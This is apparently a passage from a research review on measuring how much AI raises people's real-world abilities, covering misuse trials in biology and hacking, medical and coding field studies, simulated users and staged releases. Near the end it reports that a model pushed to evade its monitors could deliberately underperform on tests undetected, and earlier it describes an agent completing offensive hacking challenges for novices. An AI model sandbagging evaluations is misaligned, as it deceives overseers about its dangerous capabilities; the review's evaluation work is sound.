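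This looks very different from the biology questions, where 89.6% of participants gave no sign in their written responses of difficulty with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these participants had little difficulty, but some may have met a refusal and not mentioned it. The laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, and none of the three studies compared people using a model with safeguards to people using the same model without them, so they can't show how much uplift the safeguards prevented.

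Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter attackers better than refusals, because a refusal prompts people to look elsewhere. The DNA task shows how this might work, since bad advice unintentionally led many people to try approaches that didn't work. But giving wrong answers as a deliberate safeguard would also mislead honest students and researchers. An attacker could also catch some of the false answers by asking a second model. About half of Zhang and colleagues' participants with AI expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models.

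### The same challenges with 2026 agents

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the cyber trial's challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can write and run programs, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. In the 2025 trial, even technical participants with chatbots struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours.

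The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that required no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. This wasn't a user trial, because no novices took part and there was no control group. Some beginners might have trouble installing the agent or noticing that it had stopped. But they would have little else to do, unlike a chatbot user in 2025, who had to understand each suggestion, type it in correctly and work out what had gone wrong. The usual gap between how a model performs alone and how a person performs with it would therefore probably be small.

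The test's practice systems also had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond, and defenders can use AI too. One model used progress that a different model had made earlier, so at least one attempt did not start with an untouched target. Sperisen and colleagues point out that real attackers could benefit in the same way if a company only partly repairs a system after an attack. They conclude that such challenges are becoming too easy to measure new models, and that future tests need active defenders.

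### Getting started and finishing

| | Laboratory trial | Biology questions | Hacking challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices, in groups of 10 and 47 | 157 people, from novices to technical users |
| Time available | 156 hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Eight hours |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | On | On |
| Main result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Accuracy of about 17% with AI, 5% without | Mostly no significant difference in completing whole attacks |
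| Where AI seemed to help | Growing cells, and progress through most steps | Seven of the eight sets of tasks | The first questions, especially for novices |

With AI, novices got better answers to questions and tended to get further into long tasks, but neither of the trials with long tasks clearly showed that more people finished them. One explanation is that a long task has more steps where bad advice or poor execution can cause failure. In the DNA task, someone could follow ten instructions perfectly and still fail because the first choice was wrong.

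The way trials work may explain part of the pattern. Most people attempt the first stage and few reach the last, so a gain at the start is easier to detect than an equally large relative gain at the end. A trial could test for gains at later stages more directly by starting some participants there, with the earlier work already done, and comparing how well they finish with and without AI.

Every trial in the table tested 2025 models, and newer models are better at some of the steps where participants got stuck. The hacking results have probably become outdated fastest, because an AI agent can now carry out an entire practice attack. In biology, better advice would remove some of the obstacles that novices faced in 2025, but a person still has to do the laboratory work.

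## How results change from benchmark to test room to everyday use

In medicine and software, researchers can study how people use AI tools in everyday life, and both fields now have benchmark scores, controlled trials and field studies of similar tools. Researchers can't follow a misuse trial into everyday life, because real attackers don't let anyone observe them.

### Where medical advice gets lost

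In Bean and colleagues' Oxford trial, the models alone almost always named a relevant condition. People using the models did so about a third of the time, compared with nearly half the time for the control group.

The transcripts show that some of the loss happened before the model answered and more of it afterwards. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 65% to 75% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the information in the scenario. Roughly half of the people whose model had mentioned a relevant condition left it out of their final answer. The models usually suggested more than one condition, and people had little basis for choosing between them. Wording also mattered, as when two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the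 brain and one reply advised rest in a dark room while the other advised emergency care.

Medical training doesn't necessarily solve this. *Exploring patient trust* describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model.

One paper reports that a model did well by itself, but giving physicians access to it did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources. The trial included so few doctors that it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

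### What clinics add

Google's eye-screening system is an early example of a tool that had new problems outside the laboratory. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and was about as accurate as specialists in laboratory tests. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described its use in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. Testing accuracy again on good photographs would not have revealed either problem.

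Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, had to adjust its own tool, AI Consult, in a similar way. The tool uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red signal but can overrule it. With the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the next version run automatically.

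*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the new version with 49 who didn't. Penda had randomly assigned clinicians to the two groups within each of 15 clinics. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

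| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% interval) | Reduction in the next seven weeks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

During the first month, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool often answered too late to be useful. It had slowed down because so many clinicians were using it at once, a problem that the tests before launch had not shown. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, colleagues coached each other in using the tool, and Penda told clinicians how often they left a red signal unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal fell from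 35–40% to 20%. In the control group, where the tool ran silently in the background, the share stayed at about 40%.

The reduction in errors therefore probably did grow, but the error rates alone don't settle it. For treatment errors, the two periods can be compared in the same way as two trials:

ln(0.957 / 0.873) / √(0.038² + 0.034²) = 0.092 / 0.051 = 1.8

This is just below 1.96, so chance could explain the difference.

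The panel also judged the clinicians' notes rather than the patients. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing longer notes (about 600 characters against 490), so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. Their visits also took longer (a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0). When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the control group. That difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, and its staff helped write the paper.

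### Better notes and the same recovery rate

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial at Penda that used patients' health as its main measure. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and about half of their 103 clinicians had AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

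The raw rates slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted ratio favours AI, probably because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, and another had 90 and 585. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Neither result is strong evidence that the tool changed patients' health.

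An expert panel again preferred the AI group's notes. The odds that a clinician recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But most patients in primary care recover even if their clinician makes a mistake, so a better diagnosis can prevent few bad outcomes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That is roughly enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8%, according to the formula for comparing two groups, which doesn't account for patients sharing clinicians.

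Clinicians also didn't always take the advice. They followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, although a panel that reviewed 1,000 red alerts rated about 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its results may be closer to what an ordinary clinic would get. However, Penda already audits its clinicians regularly, and a clinic with lower standards might benefit more.

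### Short programming tasks

Early trials of AI coding tools used short tasks and found large gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types, took 56% less time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and estimated a time saving of about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. They warn that the effect may not carry over to other work.

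Trials with set tasks still find large effects. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany. Access to ChatGPT raised their scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, roughly doubling them. Part of the gain came from apprentices attempting tasks they would otherwise have left blank. The control group had no internet access, as in the apprentices' real exams. This comparison is reasonable for measuring what AI adds to unaided skill, but it probably overstates what AI would add at work, where people can look things up.

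### Experienced developers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of AI on real work. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

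The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.

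Critics, including one participant, raised several objections. One was that METR paid the developers $150 an hour, which gave them little reason to hurry, but pay can't easily explain the difference because they earned the same with and without AI. A more serious objection is that developers may not have submitted tasks they dreaded doing without AI, and random assignment can't correct for tasks left out. The tools were also improving quickly during the trial, so the result was already becoming outdated when METR published it.

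The trial is good evidence that AI slowed these developers on these tasks without their noticing. It is weak evidence about beginners, new projects or later tools, and Becker and colleagues warn against extending the result to those cases.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports these results:

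| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others submitted tasks but didn't finish the ones randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

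Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't affect the rest, so it saves 20% overall (16 hours instead of 20). If the developer keeps three of the four tasks where AI helps out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 7% (13 hours instead of 14).

A reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), fits this explanation. It estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers held back tasks of this kind, the true saving was larger than the measured one. METR also thinks the true saving was larger, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

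Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it unclear how many hours a task took. METR's later pilot with two Anthropic models avoided the problem of reluctant participants by letting everyone use AI.

Surveys are much easier to run than such experiments. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI. This gap may arise because people use AI to quickly build things they would not otherwise have thought worth building. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. All these estimates may be too high, since the developers in that trial overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage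 points.

### More code, but not much more software

Field studies at companies cover many more people than METR's experiments. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. AI raised their productivity by 26% on average, with most of the gain among junior developers. But field studies often measure output by lines of code or proposed changes, and Becker and colleagues point out that AI can increase these without more work getting done. A developer might write longer code for the same purpose, or split one change into three.

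Economists at MIT and the Wharton School followed 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 and measured output at several stages. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026) gives their estimates for developers who had adopted AI agents that work alongside them:

| Output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Proposed changes (pull requests) | 65% |
| Software releases | 20% |

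The developers chose when to adopt AI, so some of these increases may have other causes. Still, enthusiasm alone can't easily explain the steep drop between stages. The economists also found that the number of new apps in app stores grew faster from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

One reason for the drop is that people have to check the code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully reach the finished software. After companies adopted agents, reviewers took longer, made more comments and asked for revisions more often. A French trade report, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, puts the increase in review time at 49%. A trial that stops timing when a participant's code passes an automatic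 test would miss the extra reviewing and revision.

The newest field trial found a similar pattern among researchers. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic gave two months of access to Claude Code to 400 social scientists who had not been using coding agents. After six months, they had started 14% more data-based projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

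Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so more papers may follow. The groups also differed only somewhat in their use of AI. In the control group, 25% used it to clean data, compared with 34% of those who got Claude Code. Anthropic also found that researchers who had adopted agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't. That comparison makes AI look more useful than the randomised one does, but early adopters may have been more productive to begin with.

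### Testing the same product in both places

Medical and software studies usually change the tool, the people and the tasks at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the setting. Usability researchers have compared settings more directly by testing the same product in a laboratory and in the field, with conflicting results.

In *Is It Worth the Hassle?* (2004), Jesper Kjeldskov and colleagues tested a mobile patient-record system in a hospital and in a laboratory that imitated one. They concluded that the field test added very little. Two years later, Christian Nielsen and colleagues responded with *It's Worth the Hassle!*, which compared field and laboratory tests of another mobile system. They found significantly more problems in the field, including problems with mental workload that did not appear in the laboratory.

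A good imitation of the real setting can evidently reveal much of what a field test would, but its designers have to know which features of that setting matter. Penda's team tested AI Consult extensively before launch and still didn't foresee what would happen when all the clinics used it at once.

### Why the gaps arise

A test room can make AI look more useful than it will be in practice, or less.

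| Cause | Case | How the test room misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Task selection | A simple web server, compared with changes to a large old project | Overstates the benefit if the tasks suit AI, and understates it if people hold back tasks where AI helps most |
| Practice over time | Penda's first month, compared with the following weeks | Usually understates what people will achieve later |
| Motivation | Clinicians who didn't follow red alerts | Overstates if participants try harder than usual, and understates if they care less |
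| Workflow | Code waiting for review, or photographs waiting to upload | Usually overstates |
| The participant's own knowledge | IT apprentices, compared with developers who knew their projects well | Overstates the benefit to experts if the participants are beginners |
| Newer models | METR's estimates from early and late 2025 | Usually understates what later models will do |

Practice alone doesn't always improve users' results. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that experienced users of Claude succeed substantially more often than newcomers. But people who find a tool unhelpful tend to stop using it, so the experienced users may be the ones it suited from the start. In METR's 2025 trial, developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, the code editor most of them used. At Penda, users got coaching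 and regular feedback as well as time with the tool.

Trials can also underestimate how well people would do in everyday use, because participants may lack the motivation and knowledge of someone who is really ill. Participants in Bean and colleagues' trial had to imagine being ill. Someone with real chest pain has more reason to describe it carefully and can answer a follow-up question about whether it gets worse on the stairs, which a participant can't do if the written scenario doesn't mention stairs. But a frightened person may not read a long reply to the end. The trial can't show which effect is larger, so its result could overstate or understate how well people who are really ill would do.

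Newer models are the easiest reason for changed results to predict, but they can't fix every problem. METR notes that AI companies released four new frontier models while the 2025 laboratory trial in biology was running. A better model might have kept some of those novices from choosing the wrong DNA. It would not have improved the internet connections in the Thai clinics, and a model that writes code faster could lengthen the queue for review.

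Because these causes can have opposite effects, no standard discount turns a test-room result into a forecast of everyday use. Someone who halved the gains from a trial to predict everyday gains would have expected METR's experienced developers to be faster with AI in early 2025, but they were slower. It is more useful to ask which causes apply to a particular product and measure those directly. For the care-seeking assistant, the company could repeat the test with people who have used the app for a month, or check how many people with real symptoms read its advice to the end.

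## Simulated users, large panels, usage logs and staged releases

A company that updates its assistant for advising people on when to seek care every month can't recruit 780 people each time to test it. Instead, it could have a language model play the patient, keep a large panel of people on call, study records of real conversations, or give the update to some users before others.

### Simulated users

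A simulated user is a language model instructed to act as the person using the system. For the care-seeking assistant, it would receive a written case, describe the symptoms to the assistant, and choose how urgently to seek care. Researchers can run thousands of these conversations overnight. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulated users for maths tutoring and document writing cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation.

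Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients in their study of medical advice. These named a relevant condition in about 60% of cases, compared with about a third for real participants. The simulations did not predict where people would fail. A simulated patient is less likely than a person to leave out a symptom or overlook the right condition in a reply.

### Training a simulator on real conversations

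ChatBench offers a more detailed test, because Chang and colleagues kept all 7,336 conversations between people and the models. Only 34% of them went as a benchmark assumes, with the person restating the question almost exactly, getting an answer and submitting it. The choice of model also mattered less when people were involved. GPT-4o led Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model, by 25 percentage points when the models worked alone, by nine when people used them, and by five when people had first tried the question themselves.

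The researchers then built a simulated user from GPT-4o and trained it on the conversations covering 60% of the questions. They tested it on the remaining questions by comparing its accuracy on each one with people's.

| Predictor of people's accuracy | Correlation when people used GPT-4o | Correlation when people used Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, answering in its own words | 0.49 | 0.61 |
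| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than testing the model alone did. Its main fault was that it rarely made the mistakes people make. Training improved its predictions a lot for GPT-4o, but for the smaller model the trained simulator was only slightly more accurate than testing the model alone. Some of the remaining error is noise, because few people answered each question. The test questions came from the same subjects and the same study as the training data, so the results are only weak evidence that the simulator would work in other areas, such as medical advice.

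### Where simulators differ from people

In the largest comparison so far, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators acted as customers of the same AI agent in 165 airline and shop tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from a GPT-4o simulator. That simulator was also polite three times as often as people were. Simulators tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake.

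Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with thousands of logged conversations about coding and writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best, did not reproduce the terse, businesslike way many people write, and added greetings and thanks that real users seldom include. In the coding conversations, two sets of real users differed by 0.03 on a scale where 0 means identical behaviour. The best simulator differed from real users by 0.25, and the best mixture of two simulators by 0.23.

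Simulated users are also too similar to each other. *The Average Patient* (2026), a study of 17 models answering psychiatric questionnaires, found that simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people with the same total score. They tended to report nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas a real patient may sleep badly but have a normal appetite. When the researchers told the models they were mildly depressed, the median score was 12, although the range for mild depression is 5 to 9. Even people asked to fake the psychological effects of an injury gave answers closer to real patients' than the models did. In interviews, giving the model a real patient's symptoms to put into words restored half to two-thirds of the missing variation. This matters for sample size because 10,000 near-copies of one patient give a very narrow confidence interval around what may be the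 wrong answer.

A simulator may also represent some people worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited shoppers in four countries. In the US, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation's errors were larger for the second group. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%.

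The same study reports that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks, but part of that result may come from how the researchers chose those tasks. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some of these tasks would probably have looked easier in a second simulation too.

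Better models won't necessarily fix these problems. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably more faithful simulators. When they prompted one to behave more like the people in their study, some habits improved but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Models trained on real conversations sound more natural but tend to leave out more of the task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that even the best of them trails real users in both naturalness and covering the task.

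### Checking a simulator before relying on it

Agreement among several simulators is not enough reason to trust their result. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six simulators with real survey answers from 12 countries and found that 58% of the error was common to all six, so they often agreed on a wrong answer. Disagreement was a useful warning sign, especially for differences between countries, because an error that affects two countries equally cancels out when one country's result is subtracted from the other's.

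An uplift is also a difference, so some of a simulator's error might cancel out in the same way, but only if the error is equal in both groups, which is doubtful. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated participants answered more accurately than people. A simulated parent with only a search engine may already know the right dose, so the control group would score too high and the measured uplift would be too small. Even in Zerhoudi's surveys, 64% of the differences that were clear enough to judge were wrong by more than ten percentage points.

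Simulations can also show effects that studies with people did not find. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to reproduce 156 published experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Hullman and colleagues therefore accept simulations for exploring ideas and choosing designs, but not as a substitute for people in a study meant to confirm a claim.

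The company could check its simulator by having 200 people and the simulator judge the same cases with the same version of the assistant. It should decide beforehand how large an error it can accept. If 30% of the people miss the emergency, the 95% interval extends about six points either way. To show that the simulator's error is below ten points, its result would have to be within about four points of the human one. The company should also check:

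- whether the simulator makes the same kinds of mistakes as people, and varies as much
- whether it works for older people, less fluent writers and each level of urgency
- whether it ranks two versions of the assistant in the same order as people do
- whether it predicts people's results better than the assistant's score alone.

This check needs people whose conversations the company did not use to build the simulator, because the simulator may match those people better than it matches new users. In Dou and colleagues' study, adding user profiles raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring, but the researchers had extracted each profile from the real conversation they were simulating. A developer has no such profile for someone who hasn't used the product yet.

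Human and simulated results can also be combined, a method that Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. Suppose simulated versions of the same 200 people miss 14% of emergencies, and another 5,000 simulated users, drawn from the same population, miss 12%. The simplest corrected estimate is:

12% + (30% − 14%) = 28%

The real participants' results correct for the simulator's overly optimistic ones, and the large simulation suggests that the 200 participants had slightly harder cases than average. Adding the simulation only modestly reduces the number of real participants needed. If real and simulated results for the same person correlate at 0.5, the best weighting of the two sources makes 200 people about as informative as 267 would be without the simulation (200 / (1 − 0.5²)).

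### Large panels

Recruiting people once and testing many products with them also saves time. NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) tests each application in three ways. In model testing, researchers send it preset prompts to check what it can do. In red-teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as ordinary customers might. The rules can be harmless substitutes for serious ones. For example, a rule against revealing the ending of a television series can stand in for a rule against disclosing confidential information.

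In ARIA's pilot, the risk scores for the meal planner and the television application differed across the three testing methods, which suggests that the methods can't replace each other. The pilot had no control group, so it measured how the applications behaved with people but not whether people were better off using them.

In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME). Its "testing sandbox" would have thousands of remote panellists do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. The panellists would report how they phrased requests, when they got confused, and whether they ignored the AI or gave up. Automated scripts would run the same tasks without people, and a "metrics hub" would turn both sets of results into regular indicators that organisations could compare. A transport company, for example, might learn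 which steps in rerouting passengers can run automatically and which still need a dispatcher.

The proposal would solve the recruitment problem and reach many kinds of users, but it has no results yet. Comparing panellists with scripts shows the gap between the model alone and the model with a user, but doesn't measure uplift. To measure that, FRAME would need to randomly assign some panellists to do the tasks without the AI, which would be easy with a panel of that size. The proposal also relies partly on people's own accounts, which were badly wrong in METR's trial of experienced developers. Panellists who test AI every month will become unusually good at it, so the organisers would need to keep replacing some of them.

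### Usage logs

Developers already have records of millions of real conversations. Anthropic built a system called Clio to study them without reading people's private messages (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, and the system groups similar summaries, describes each group without personal details and discards groups with too few users, so analysts see only the descriptions. In a million conversations with Claude, coding was the most common use. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. OpenAI has similarly used automated classifiers, and found that by mid-2025 more than 70% of ChatGPT messages had nothing to do with work, so testing only office tasks would have missed most of what users did.

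Usage logs are useful for choosing the tasks in a trial and for finding rare problems. A dangerous reply that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will appear about 100 times in a million logged conversations, while a trial with 780 conversations has about an 8% chance of containing one.

Usage logs are much less useful for judging success. If a parent stops typing after the chatbot names the right dose, the parent may have measured it correctly, misread it or given up. Another model can grade the replies, but as Chang and colleagues point out, real conversations don't include a correct answer or a statement of what the user wanted. If the parent never mentioned the child's weight, the grading model lacks that information too. Feedback buttons help only a little because, according to Schwartz and Waters, they tend to register problems late and miss people who have already stopped using the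 product.

Logs also include only people who used the AI. Comparing users with non-users, or heavy users with light ones, does not replace random assignment, because people choose how much to use the product.

### Staged releases

A staged release can supply the missing comparison, because users who don't have the product yet can serve as a control group. Companies often give a new product to some users first because their computers can't serve everyone at once. One of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw this as an inexpensive opportunity for research.

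Suppose the company releases its assistant in the north of a country in March and in the south in June. The assistant might help people with heart attacks get to hospital sooner, and hospitals record how long patients take to arrive whether or not they used the app.

| Region | Reached hospital within two hours, before March | March to May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, with the assistant | 40% | 47% | +7 points |
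| South, still waiting | 44% | 46% | +2 points |

Subtracting the south's change from the north's gives an estimated effect of five points, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Comparing the regions only after the release would give one point, but would ignore the north's worse starting position. Using only the north's change would give seven points, but some of that change would probably have happened anyway.

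The estimate is fair only if the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. The company can't observe that directly, but it can check whether they changed by similar amounts in earlier years. It also has to rule out other causes, such as a new ambulance station in the north. People in the south must not be able to get the app early, and hospitals must record arrival times the same way throughout. Most importantly, the company must not have chosen the north because it expected the app to do well there. Paskov and colleagues list user tiers among the practical reasons for releasing in stages, but comparing tiers needs care because paying customers are likely to differ from free users in income, skill and motivation.

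With only two regions, anything else that happens in one of them can look like an effect of the assistant, even with thousands of patients. Low uptake is another problem. If only a tenth of the northern patients had used the assistant, a five-point change in the region would require an implausible 50-point effect on those who did. A more plausible ten-point effect on users would change the regional figure by one point, and detecting a one-point change takes about 100 times as many patients as detecting a ten-point change.

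Both problems are smaller if the company opens a waiting list and admits half the people on it at random. Everyone on the list wanted the app, so the two halves should be equally motivated, and many more of those admitted will use it. The release is then a randomised trial in everyday life. The company would have to follow up both halves in the same way, perhaps with a questionnaire after three months, and the comparison ends once everyone has access.

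A staged release can't replace testing before release, because the first users bear the risk if the product is harmful. It is also a poor way to study misuse, because attackers are unlikely to answer questionnaires and can borrow an account while they are still on the waiting list.

The ratings below are rough, and an ordinary uplift trial is included for comparison.

| Method | Cost | Speed | Causal strength | Realism |
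|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial with new participants | High | Months | Strong | Medium, because tasks are assigned |
| Simulated users | Very low, plus the cost of checking them against people | Hours | Weak for claims about people, even with random assignment | Low |
| Large standing panel | High to set up, lower for each test | Days or weeks | Strong with a random control group, weak without one | Medium |
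| Usage logs | Low for the developer | Days, but only after release | Weak | High, though the outcome is usually hidden |
| Staged release | Low if the company is releasing in stages anyway | Weeks or months | Strong if the order is random, otherwise moderate at best | High |

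## Using user trials with benchmarks in a safety decision

Usage logs and staged releases provide evidence only after people have the product. If a model might help someone build a weapon, its developer has to choose safeguards before release. Developers usually rely on benchmark scores, tests in which experts try to misuse the model, and sometimes a user trial.

### When a low score was enough

Someone who wants to make a virus has to solve many laboratory problems. If a model answers questions about those problems much worse than specialists, it probably can't replace a specialist's help, and the developer has little reason to test how well people use it. A high score doesn't prove that the model can replace that help, because a person also has to ask the right questions, recognise good advice and carry it out.

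A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. In the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" evaluations, which can show that a model is below a danger threshold, from "rule-in" evaluations, which are meant to show that it has crossed the threshold. Rule-in evaluations are harder to run and typically involve uplift trials.

Many of the rule-out tests in biology no longer work. Experts average 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below the experts' level to comfortably above it within a year, and Claude Mythos 5.1 now scores 58%. SecureBio, which designed the test, found in April 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat every expert score on its tests of biological knowledge. Once models are this far ahead of experts, evaluators learn little from a few more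 points about what a novice could do with the models.

A low score is also reliable evidence only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught.

### Four combinations of results

| | No measured uplift | Large measured uplift |
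|---|---|---|
| **Low benchmark score** | Release with ordinary safeguards | Add safeguards, and find out what the benchmark missed |
| **High benchmark score** | Prepare stronger safeguards, and find out why people didn't benefit | Strong safeguards before release, or no release |

A low benchmark score and no measured uplift in the user trial together make the strongest case for release. The developer still needs to show that it got the model's best performance on the benchmark and that the trial was large enough to rule out an uplift that would matter.

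A low benchmark score with a large uplift in the trial suggests that the benchmark tests the wrong things. A model that can't solve a problem alone might still explain it well enough for a person to solve it, or encourage a beginner who would otherwise give up. The developer should check whether the control group had a fair chance and whether the trial was so small that luck could explain the result. If neither explains the uplift, the developer should rely on the trial, because it is closer to how someone would use the model to cause harm.

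In the 2025 laboratory trial, by contrast, models that beat virologists on benchmarks gave novices no significant advantage in completing the core tasks. That result justifies somewhat less alarm about novices using those models, but not dropping safeguards, because much of the failure in the DNA task came from bad advice that later models may not give.

How reassuring such a result is depends on the trial's power. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model doubles novices' odds of success, and otherwise has no effect. It runs a trial with a 5% risk of a false alarm and finds no significant uplift. With 36% power, which is what the laboratory trial had for a doubling, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to:

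(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 40%

With 90% power, it would fall to about 10%.

A high benchmark score combined with a large uplift in the user trial is the clearest warning. The developer may argue that the trial's task was easier than a real attack, but it should have strong safeguards in place while it investigates whether that is true.

### Anthropic's trials

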